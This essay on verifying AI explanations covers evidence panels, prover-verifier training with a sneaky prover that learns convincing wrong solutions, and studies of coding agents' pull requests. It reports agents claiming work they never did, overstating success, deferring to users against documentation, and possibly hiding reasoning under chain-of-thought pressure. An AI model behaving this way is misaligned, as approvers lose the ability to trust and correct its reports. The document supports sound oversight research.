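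To make this possible, the chatbot does its analysis with a fixed set of tools that record each step and its result in a table. When it writes the reply, it links each claim to the relevant cells. The panel therefore records the tools' actual calculations, and the approver doesn't have to rely on the model to recall them accurately. But the model still chooses which cell to link to which claim, and the record doesn't show why the model reported one fact and not another.

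#### Two experiments on data links

Law and colleagues tested the panels in two experiments, each with 90 people whose jobs involved data analysis. Participants rated ten statements about an online shop from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). A third saw only the statements, a third also saw the code and its output, and a third saw the panels.

In the first experiment, the average rating was 0.93 for statements alone, 2.44 with code and 2.55 with panels. All ten statements were correct, so this result can't show whether the panels help people tell correct statements from incorrect ones.

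The second experiment is more informative because four of the ten statements were wrong. Two misstated a correct result, for example by reporting 1,844 times as "over 2,000 times". The other two came from a calculation with a missing step. One gave email's share of traffic among users aged 45 to 70, but the calculation covered users of all ages. Like a Lean proof of the wrong statement, the calculation was valid but answered a different question.

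| Average rating | Correct statements | Wrong statements | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements only | 1.11 | 1.63 | −0.52 |
| With code | 2.40 | 0.03 | 2.37 |
| With panels | 2.79 | −2.17 | 4.96 |

Without supporting material, people found the wrong statements slightly more believable than the correct ones. The panels produced by far the largest difference, but participants who saw them were also told which statements were wrong, because the experiment simulated a fact-checking tool that marks wrong claims in red and highlights the conflicting figure in the panel. To separate the two effects, researchers would need one group that sees panels without the red marks and another that sees the marks without panels.

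The red marks in the experiment were also always right. A real fact-checking tool will sometimes miss an error and present a wrong claim as correct, and the experiment didn't test how people would react to that. If the missing step in the email calculation were not marked, people would have to notice that something was absent from the panel, which is probably harder than spotting a wrong number.

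The group with code rated the chatbot's reliability at 1.80, although four of its ten statements were wrong, while the group with panels rated it at 0.77. One participant who had read the code concluded that the facts mostly matched it. About half of the group with code had little or no programming experience, so they could inspect the code, but it was of limited use to them.

The experiments measured only how accurate the statements seemed, and Law and colleagues say that they did not test whether people made better decisions.

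#### Costs and failures

Someone has to build the tools that keep the records. Law and colleagues met an experienced analyst every week for two months to settle on nine operations, all for website visits. The approver also has to spend time looking at the evidence, since a link to it offers no protection if nobody opens it.

Some failures are easy to see, such as a passage that doesn't mention the claim or a panel with a different number. It is harder to notice when the source itself is wrong, or when the model shows a passage that supports its claim but leaves out the next paragraph, which withdraws it. An approver can guard against such omissions by occasionally opening the full source, especially when a claim is surprising.

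An approver can check a claim using evidence that the model didn't use. In the fact-checking tool, one AI system makes a claim, then another recalculates it. The panel shows the second calculation, which is good evidence about whether the claim is right, even though it would be an unfaithful account of how the first system arrived at it. The first system's sincerity doesn't matter either, because a made-up figure will conflict with the data whether or not the system believed it.

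### Adding outside information

If approvers lack the time or knowledge to inspect the evidence, another AI system can do some of the checking and add its findings to the explanation. Zhu and colleagues tested two ways of doing this, using their measure of error verifiability, on which 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Both methods rewrite the explanation but leave the answer unchanged, even if it is wrong.

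In a method for mathematics called reflect-and-rephrase, a model compares the solution with several alternative solutions to the same problem and notes where they agree and differ. It then rewrites the explanation and marks the points of disagreement as uncertain. For example, if four other attempts get a different value in the third step, the approver learns that this step needs a closer look.

For factual questions, the oracle-rephrase method splits the explanation into single claims, and a stronger model (Claude Sonnet 4.5) judges each to be correct, incorrect or impossible to verify. The rewritten explanation includes a note next to each claim that has a problem.

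They compared these methods with three kinds of rewording that added no information: numbered steps, a more formal style and simpler language. The table shows how much each method changed the scores of explanations by three small open models. The original explanations scored between 0.63 and 0.78.

| Test questions | Rewording only | Reflect-and-rephrase | Oracle-rephrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | −0.017 to +0.030 | +0.024 to +0.061 | Not tested |
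| Primary-school word problems | −0.080 to −0.015 | +0.027 to +0.083 | Not tested |
| General knowledge | 0.000 to +0.043 | 0.000 to +0.036 | +0.045 to +0.086 |
| Questions that invite confident errors | −0.014 to +0.026 | −0.069 to +0.007 | +0.026 to +0.069 |

The gains are modest but consistent. Reflect-and-rephrase mainly helped raters spot wrong answers. If the largest gain, 0.083, came entirely from the two groups of wrong answers, raters would have caught about 17 more of every 100 errors.

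Reflect-and-rephrase didn't work reliably on factual questions. Zhu and colleagues suggest that comparing solutions exposes errors in calculations, because the steps have to fit together, but that each factual claim has to be checked separately. If a model hasn't learned a date, comparing what others wrote won't show which date is correct.

#### Why rewording and stated confidence didn't help

Rewording fails because it doesn't reveal an error that the original explanation gave no sign of. On the word problems, all three styles made errors harder to detect for all three models, perhaps because the rewriting removed some of the clumsiness that had made raters suspicious.

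Having the model say how confident it is seems more promising. Zhu and colleagues measured confidence in three ways: the probability the model assigned to its own words, the score it gave itself, and the probability it assigned to "True" when asked whether its answer was correct. They then reworded the least confident explanations to sound uncertain and varied the share they reworded from none to all.

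The score was usually highest when the researchers reworded either all of the explanations or none of them, and the improvement was typically below 0.02. If models were less confident when they were wrong, rewording only some explanations should have scored highest. Making every explanation sound uncertain worked about as well as choosing the doubtful ones. So a model can report its confidence sincerely without giving the approver any useful information, because it is often just as confident when it is wrong as when it is right.

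#### What the results leave open

Zhu and colleagues used only AI raters in these tests, and a person may respond differently to a warning. The tests also don't show that the explanation is still needed. An approver might do just as well with only the fact-checker's verdict or a note that most of the alternative solutions reached another answer. If the fact-checker is reliable enough, a developer could also use it to correct the answer before the approver sees it. The notes are most useful when the fact-checker is uncertain, because the approver can then check one claim instead of the whole answer.

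Both methods require extra computation, and oracle-rephrase also requires access to a stronger model. The approver may recognize a false alarm on looking into it, but gets no sign when the methods miss an error. Alternative solutions can all rest on the same misreading of a question, particularly if the same model wrote them, and a fact-checker may share the misconception it is supposed to catch. An explanation that reports agreement could then do harm, as matching but wrong assessments did in the used-car study by Mishra and colleagues.

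The rewritten explanation may be less faithful than the original. It can include doubts that played no part in producing the answer, and a different model may have written it. The original model may firmly believe a claim marked incorrect in the notes. The rewritten explanation is more useful to the approver because it contains something the original model didn't supply.

### Training models to be easy to check

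The remaining option is to train the model so that its explanations make errors easier to spot. The best-known attempt is by Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They worked with school maths problems whose answers they knew, and with models from the GPT-4 family in three roles:

- The **helpful prover** earns a reward for writing solutions that are right and convince the verifier.
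- The **sneaky prover** earns a reward for writing solutions that are wrong and convince the verifier.
- The **verifier**, a much smaller model, learns to tell the right solutions from the wrong ones.

The two provers are the same model with different instructions. In each round of training, the researchers train a new verifier on solutions from earlier rounds, then train the provers against it. Because the verifier has trained on earlier sneaky provers' solutions, the sneaky prover needs a subtler mistake to fool it. The helpful prover has to write solutions that the verifier can distinguish from convincing but wrong ones. Unlike in debate, the verifier judges one solution at a time, and no opponent points out the flaws.

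One late solution by the sneaky prover shows how subtle the mistakes became. Two flatmates want to paint 1,150 square feet and split the cost. A gallon of paint covers 400 square feet and costs $50. The solution divides 1,150 by 400, gets 3.25, rounds up to four gallons and concludes that each flatmate pays $100. The method is right and the text reads well, but 1,150 / 400 is 2.875, so three gallons are enough and each flatmate pays $75.

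#### What happened when people checked the solutions

The researchers first trained a model only to get the right answers. It became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became almost unintelligible. According to OpenAI's summary of the study, people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when checking these highly optimised solutions as when checking less optimised ones.

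The helpful prover did better. About 70 people with 45 seconds per solution made nearly 16,000 judgments, and they judged solutions from later rounds of training faster and more accurately. By the end, the helpful prover's solutions were as easy to judge as those the model had written before any of this training, and more of them were correct. The study's most interesting result is that making solutions checkable for a small model also made them more checkable for people, even though nobody had trained the model on human judgments.

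The evidence on the sneaky prover is weaker. People found its solutions harder to judge in later rounds, but this finding comes from a pilot study with ten people who saw the rounds in order over about a month. Kirchner and colleagues warn that practice or fatigue may have affected the results.

#### The cost in accuracy

The helpful prover solved fewer problems than the model trained only for right answers, a loss researchers call the legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the figures at 60% and 80%, respectively. An approver who checks every solution might accept that loss, but one who usually has no time to check would be better off with the more accurate model.

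The method also needs problems with known answers, and the study covered only one kind of easy problem. It worked with verifiers trained using between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. Training became unstable when the verifier used a ten-thousandth, and when the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read.

This option requires the most trust because no single explanation can show that the training worked. When the training fails, the approver sees a clear, convincing and wrong solution, which is what the sneaky prover learned to write. Only a test with known errors, like the one described earlier, would reveal the problem. Changing the prompt is also enough to turn the helpful prover into the sneaky one, so a developer has to make sure that nothing else triggers the sneaky behaviour.

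#### Separating the solution from the explanation

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that they were asking too much of one text by having it both help the model find the answer and convince a reader. They suggested training a second model to turn the first model's working into a readable justification. Kim and Lee did this in 2026. They trained a solver model only to get right answers, then trained one translator to rewrite its solutions for a small verifier without changing the answer, and a second, "sneaky" translator to argue for wrong answers.

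| Model | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained for both, as in 2024 | 22.3% |

The loss in accuracy almost disappeared. The comparison probably exaggerates the advantage, because the model trained for both tasks couldn't reason before writing its proof, and Kim and Lee acknowledge that this may also have lowered its score. The models were also small and old. Most importantly, no people judged the translations. Kim and Lee observed that the translations became shorter and more structured, but the results on rewording show that a tidy explanation isn't necessarily easier to check.

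They call a translator faithful if it keeps the solver's answer, and theirs did so in 99.8% of cases. This is much weaker than faithfulness as defined here. If the solver guesses an answer and the translator writes a neat derivation of it, they would count the translation as faithful, although it describes a computation that never happened. When the solver is wrong, the translator's task in their theory is to make the wrong answer convincing. The approver's only protection is that the verifier has forced the translator to write in a form that makes errors visible.

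### Could training for checkability make explanations less faithful?

A model trained to write checkable explanations could still write unfaithful ones, because the rewards don't depend on faithfulness. In the 2024 study, the helpful prover's reward depended on whether the answer was right and whether the verifier found the solution convincing. If the model finds an answer in a way that is hard to follow and then writes a textbook solution, it gets the same reward as if it had used the textbook method. The reward doesn't depend on what the model believes either, so the explanation could also be insincere.

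In some cases, however, training a model to write clearly may leave its explanation faithful. A model that writes its solution before its answer may need the text to work out the answer. If so, training the text to be clear would also make the computation clearer. The loss in accuracy fits this view, because a model that could do all its reasoning internally should lose little by having to write clearly. But the loss may have other causes. Kirchner and colleagues suggest, for instance, that the helpful prover became less accurate late in each round because it shared its parameters with the sneaky one.

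The more serious concern is what a model leaves out. If a verifier is less likely to accept solutions that contain guesses or shortcuts, the model has an incentive to stop mentioning them, whether or not it stops using them. Kirchner and colleagues warn that pressure on the chain of thought may make a model more likely to hide its intentions. Something similar may have happened in the workplace simulation by Taraz and colleagues, where telling agents not to lie mainly made them acknowledge their false claims less often.

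Neither study of prover-verifier games measured faithfulness, so the size of the effect is unknown. Researchers could measure it fairly easily by saving the model after each round of training and running the hint and prediction tests on its explanations. If the scores fell while people judged its solutions more accurately, training for checkability would have made the explanations less faithful.

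Until somebody does this, it is probably safer to keep two texts. The developer puts no pressure on the chain of thought to look good and monitors it for misbehaviour, while a separate model writes the explanation for the approver. The approver has to know that this explanation is an argument for the answer, not a report of how the original model found it. The chain of thought may still be hard to read, since the model that Kirchner and colleagues trained only for right answers ended up writing text that people could hardly follow.

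## Deciding which property an approval needs: a code change worked through

An approver rarely has time to test an explanation for all three properties, and usually doesn't need to. If they only want to decide whether to accept one output, they need an explanation that is sufficient for checking it, such as the factor pair for 8,633.

Faithfulness matters when someone wants to predict how the system will handle other inputs, or to repair it, because both depend on what drives its outputs. Sincerity matters when the approver suspects the system is misleading them. If it is, they have reason to doubt its other claims too, including those they can't check.

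The approver can stop testing once no result of the next test would change the decision.

### An invented case

Suppose an online shop sometimes charges customers twice when they click "Pay" twice. A developer asks an AI coding agent to fix this. The agent changes 40 lines of code and submits them with a description that makes four claims:

| Claim | How the approver can check it |
|---|---|
| "The payment service now ignores a second request for an order that is already paid." | Read the diff, the list of added and removed lines |
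| "All tests pass." | Read the log of the test run |
| "This fixes the double charges." | Recreate the problem and see whether it still occurs |
| "I put the check on the server because browsers can't be relied on." | Rerun the task with changed instructions |

The changed code can still charge a customer twice. It looks up whether the order is paid, charges the customer and then marks the order as paid. If two requests arrive a few milliseconds apart, both can pass the lookup before either marks the order. The existing tests miss this because they send the second request after the first has finished. The agent believes all four claims, so its description is sincere.

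### Which test to run first

The approver should start with checks that take a minute or two. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, suggest making sure the diff isn't empty, asking whether the description is too short for the amount of code, and looking for leftover template text. The approver should also make sure the test log belongs to the submitted version. In *AgentSWE* (2026), where AI systems built other AI agents, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program worked on both development cases, but the submitted file differed from every version it had run. If a change fails one of these checks, the approver can send it back without checking further.

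Next, the approver looks for a sufficient check of the most important claim, that the double charges will stop. They can send pairs of simultaneous requests to a test copy of the shop. They should try this on the old code first, because a test that finds no double charges there can't detect the fault. If the new code also charges twice, the approver rejects the change and stops there, even if the agent was sincere and described its reasoning accurately.

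If 1,000 pairs produce no double charge, the true rate under those conditions is probably below 0.3%. The approver still has to read the 40 lines, because the test can't show that the change does no harm elsewhere. If the lines are clear and the other tests pass, the approver can accept the change without further checks.

Testing for faithfulness makes sense only if the agent will do more work for the shop or somebody wants to correct its habits. The agent's stated reason suggests it will put similar checks on the server in future. But suppose its instructions also included "Don't edit the checkout page before the sale". The developer could run the task 20 times with that sentence and 20 times without. If the agent chose the server 19 times with the sentence and only six without, the stated reason left out something important. A developer who relied on that reason would expect server checks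 in later tasks and often not get them.

The same method can guide a repair. The developer adds "consider simultaneous requests" to the instructions and repeats the task. If the fault disappears in nearly every run, they can stop, even if they don't fully understand why it arose.

The test for sincerity usually comes last, after the approver has found a claim that the agent could have known was false. Suppose the agent wrote that all tests had passed, but the log shows two failures. The approver can give the log to the model in a fresh session and ask neutrally how many tests failed. If it consistently answers "two", the original claim was probably insincere, and the approver should recheck other changes they accepted on the agent's word. If it misreads the log every time, the problem is competence. The timing fault is harder to test this way, because asking about simultaneous requests would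 draw the model's attention to a problem it may never have considered.

This order is wrong if the approver already suspects sabotage. An agent hiding a harmful change would put it where the approver's tests wouldn't detect it, so passing those tests would be weak evidence that the change is safe. The approver should then investigate the agent before accepting anything they can't check completely.

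### How often descriptions and code disagree

A pull request is a proposed change together with its description. In January 2026, Gong and colleagues published an analysis of 23,247 pull requests by five AI coding agents on GitHub, a website for sharing code. They scored how well each description matched the diff by checking whether its length suited the amount of code, whether the file types it mentioned were the ones the agent had changed, and whether its wording fit the type of task. By this measure, 406 pull requests (1.7%) had a serious mismatch.

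The researchers also classified 432 full or partial mismatches by hand into eight types. In 45.4% of them, the agent described changes it hadn't made. In another 22.0%, it left out significant changes, and in 18.8%, the text was generic or incomplete.

Project maintainers accepted 28.3% of the seriously mismatched requests and 80.0% of the others. The mismatched requests they accepted also took longer to merge, 55.8 hours on average compared with 16.0 for the others. The difference in acceptance persisted when the researchers controlled for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change, but it doesn't show that reviewers noticed the mismatch. GitHub Copilot submitted 234 of the 406 seriously mismatched requests, and maintainers accepted only 3.4% of those. Without Copilot, the published figures give acceptance rates of about 62% for seriously mismatched requests and 82% for the others.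 Some requests may also have been unfinished, since the researchers' warning signs include empty diffs and the phrase "I'm starting to work on it".

The score is also imprecise. On 600 requests that the researchers had labelled by hand, it detected only 55% of the clear mismatches, and about a quarter of its alarms were false.

A slightly larger study, *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026), found descriptions generally consistent with the edits. It compared 24,014 requests by AI agents with 5,081 by people. The researchers used language models to turn each description and diff into a list of numbers, then measured how similar the lists were. On one measure, the average similarity was 0.94 for agents and 0.93 for people, and agents also scored slightly higher on the others.

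The two results are compatible, since nearly all descriptions can be free of serious mismatches when 1.7% have one. They aren't independent, though, because both studies used the same collection of pull requests. Ogenrwot and Businge included only requests that maintainers had merged, which excludes many of the worst. They also didn't report how a description scores against an unrelated diff, so it is hard to tell how much agreement a score of 0.94 represents. Even a high similarity score doesn't show that a description is correct, because "This fixes the double charges" would suit a diff about repeated payments whether or not the fix worked.

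Checking descriptions against the agent's work gives a much less favourable result. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 reports by coding agents with the records of what the agents had done, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. (They call such claims "unfaithful", but they tested them against work records, not against the model's computation.)

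In a separate set of 339 claims that agents retracted after a user objected, 69% overstated what the work achieved. One agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program and assured the user that it should start normally, but it hung on the user's next attempt. The test did pass, as the tests in the payment case did, but it didn't support the agent's conclusion. An approver should therefore expect most descriptions to match the diff, but still check any claim that the change works.

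Software can do some of this checking. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim with the work records. It found 87% of the unsupported claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. The same model found only 60% when the researchers simply asked it to look for unfaithful claims. These figures may be somewhat too high because, as the researchers acknowledge, their labels could share errors with the detector.

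### More code, less human review

Even a checkable change is of little use if nobody checks it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, July 2026) reports on 802 developers at a software company that aimed to double the number of merged requests per engineer with AI. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the number of requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, and the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times.

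| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Throughout the period, about half of the requests had a human approval without comment. Those reviewers may have read carefully before approving, but the record doesn't show whether they did.

The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality. Perhaps the lost reviews had caught few serious faults, or the AI reviewers caught them instead. But developers reverse a faulty change only if somebody notices the fault. He and colleagues note that their measures don't cover defects, incidents or code that is hard to maintain. They studied a single company with unusually favourable conditions for AI, so the numbers may not apply elsewhere.

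*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests on public GitHub projects get no review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), a study of AI research projects, found that people typically reviewed AI-written requests 8.1 percentage points less often than others. The gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it.

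Well-written descriptions could make this problem less visible. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,590 developers at a large company. Among those who compared their current reviews with the time before AI-assisted coding, 47% said they saw descriptions that lacked necessary context less often, and 20% said more often. But 49% said they more often met authors who couldn't explain or justify a change, and 26% said less often. The descriptions seem to have improved while the people submitting them understood their changes less.

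Presentation may also affect how quickly reviewers decide. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that requests with more structured descriptions tended to get faster responses, though they may also have contained simpler changes. OpenAI's Codex used the most headings and lists, and half of its completed requests were merged or closed within about 72 seconds. That is rarely enough time to check the code, though some developers may have read it before the request was opened.

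### What a check adds

An invented example shows how much difference a check can make. Suppose an agent submits 200 changes, of which 20 are defective. The approver first judges them from the descriptions alone, and then a similar approver judges them with tests they can run:

| | Descriptions alone | With tests |
|---|---|---|
| Defective changes accepted, out of 20 | 14 | 4 |
| Sound changes accepted, out of 180 | 175 | 171 |
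| Defective share of accepted changes | 14 / 189 = 7.4% | 4 / 175 = 2.3% |

If the approver accepted everything, 10% of the accepted changes would be defective, so reading the descriptions helps a little. The tests help much more, but using them means rejecting four more sound changes.

Even with the tests, the approver accepts 95% of the sound changes but rejects only 80% of the defective ones, which falls short of a standard of 95% for both. Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm a defect would do.

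### Taking an honest expert's word

People reasonably accept many things they can't check. A patient can't verify a radiologist's reading of a scan, but would usually be foolish to ignore it. If an AI system has more knowledge than the approver and tests show that it is sincere, accepting its claims may seem just as reasonable. Always requiring an explanation sufficient for checking would also leave much of the system's knowledge unused.

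This is a good argument, but the patient relies on more than the radiologist's honesty. An honest radiologist who often misreads scans is still dangerous. To trust an expert's word, we need evidence that their sincere judgements are usually right, that they know when they might be wrong, and that others would catch some of their mistakes.

The first kind of evidence is a track record on similar questions. A tester can give an AI model thousands of questions with known answers, far more than a radiologist would have time for. But the record is direct evidence only about that model doing that kind of work. It is only indirect evidence about the model's successor, which may arrive soon. Three new frontier models came out within about five months during the study by He and colleagues.

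The type of claim also matters, because an agent can be reliable about unfinished work and still fail to correct its user. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested 14 setups of coding agents. In 12 runs, most never took a shortcut and then reported the job as done. When a user insisted on something the project's documentation contradicted, Codex and Gemini 3.5 Flash went along without mentioning the contradiction in all six replies, while Claude Code never did.

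The second requirement is calibrated confidence. If an agent is 90% sure of each of 100 changes, about 90 should be sound. Calibration isn't enough by itself. In the example above, an agent that was 90% sure of all 200 changes would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help the approver choose between them.

Suppose instead that it was 98% sure of 150 changes and 66% sure of the other 50, and that these figures were accurate. The first group would contain three defects and the second 17. The approver could accept the 150 without checking and spend all their time on the other 50. Testimony this good would be as useful as the tests. But when Zhu and colleagues reworded explanations to reflect the models' confidence, the change barely helped raters spot errors, so an approver shouldn't assume that an agent's confidence is this informative.

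The third requirement is independent experts. If two reviewers each miss 20% of defects, both will miss 4% if their mistakes are unrelated, but 20% if they always make the same mistakes. Two copies of one model may be close to the second case, and models from different companies may still miss some of the same defects because they were trained on similar text. A tester can measure the overlap by giving both reviewers changes with known defects and counting how many they both miss.

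AI-written code often fails these conditions. Reviewers used to adjust their scrutiny to the author, but one developer told Newman and colleagues that every change now needs checking "as if an intern has written the code". Rahman, Alam and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners for *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) and also found that reviewers tend to rely less on the author's track record for AI-written requests. If the person who submits the code can't explain it, their approval adds little to the agent's own claims.

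*AgentSWE* found nine final reports that the records contradicted. All nine claimed completion, while none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure was contradicted. An approver can therefore probably trust an admission of incomplete or failed work more than a claim of success, although the numbers are small.

### When no sufficient explanation is available

Suppose the agent fixes the double charges by rewriting the whole payment service, and the approver doesn't have time to check the result. The approver has four options.

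Approvers can refuse a change. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 43.9% of respondents would typically block an AI-written request if part of it remained uncertain, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one. But if approvers refuse the fix, the shop goes on charging customers twice. In the invented example, an approver who reads only descriptions accepts 12.5 sound changes for every defective one. If a defect does more than 12.5 times as much harm as a sound change does good, rejecting everything is better than relying on those descriptions. With the tests, that threshold rises to about 43 times.

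The approver can narrow the request. The agent could leave the rest of the service alone, add a database rule that permits only one payment record per order, and make the code create that record before it charges the card. The approver then has to check one rule and the order of two steps, which is much easier than testing every possible timing. Splitting a large change into smaller ones can also help, but somebody still has to check that the parts work together.

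A third option is to approve only a part of the change that can be reversed. The shop could run the new service alongside the old one, recording which payments it would refuse without refusing any. After a week, the approver can compare that list with the real duplicates. If the results are good, the new service could handle 1% of payments, with a person watching for errors and a way to switch back to the old code. This works only for effects that the shop can undo and faults that somebody will notice. For example, the shop can refund a double charge, but it can't restore a customer's deleted records without a copy.

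Finally, the approver can rely on testimony and record that they did. This is reasonable if the agent has done well on similar changes or a mistake would do little harm. The record should name the model and version, list the claims that nobody checked, and give the reason for accepting them. Otherwise, as Yang and colleagues warn, later developers and agents may read the original report and treat its claims as established.

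Somebody should also record the outcome later and thoroughly check a random sample of the accepted changes, because many defects never come to light by themselves. Without those checks, a hundred approvals based on the agent's word show only that nobody has noticed a problem.
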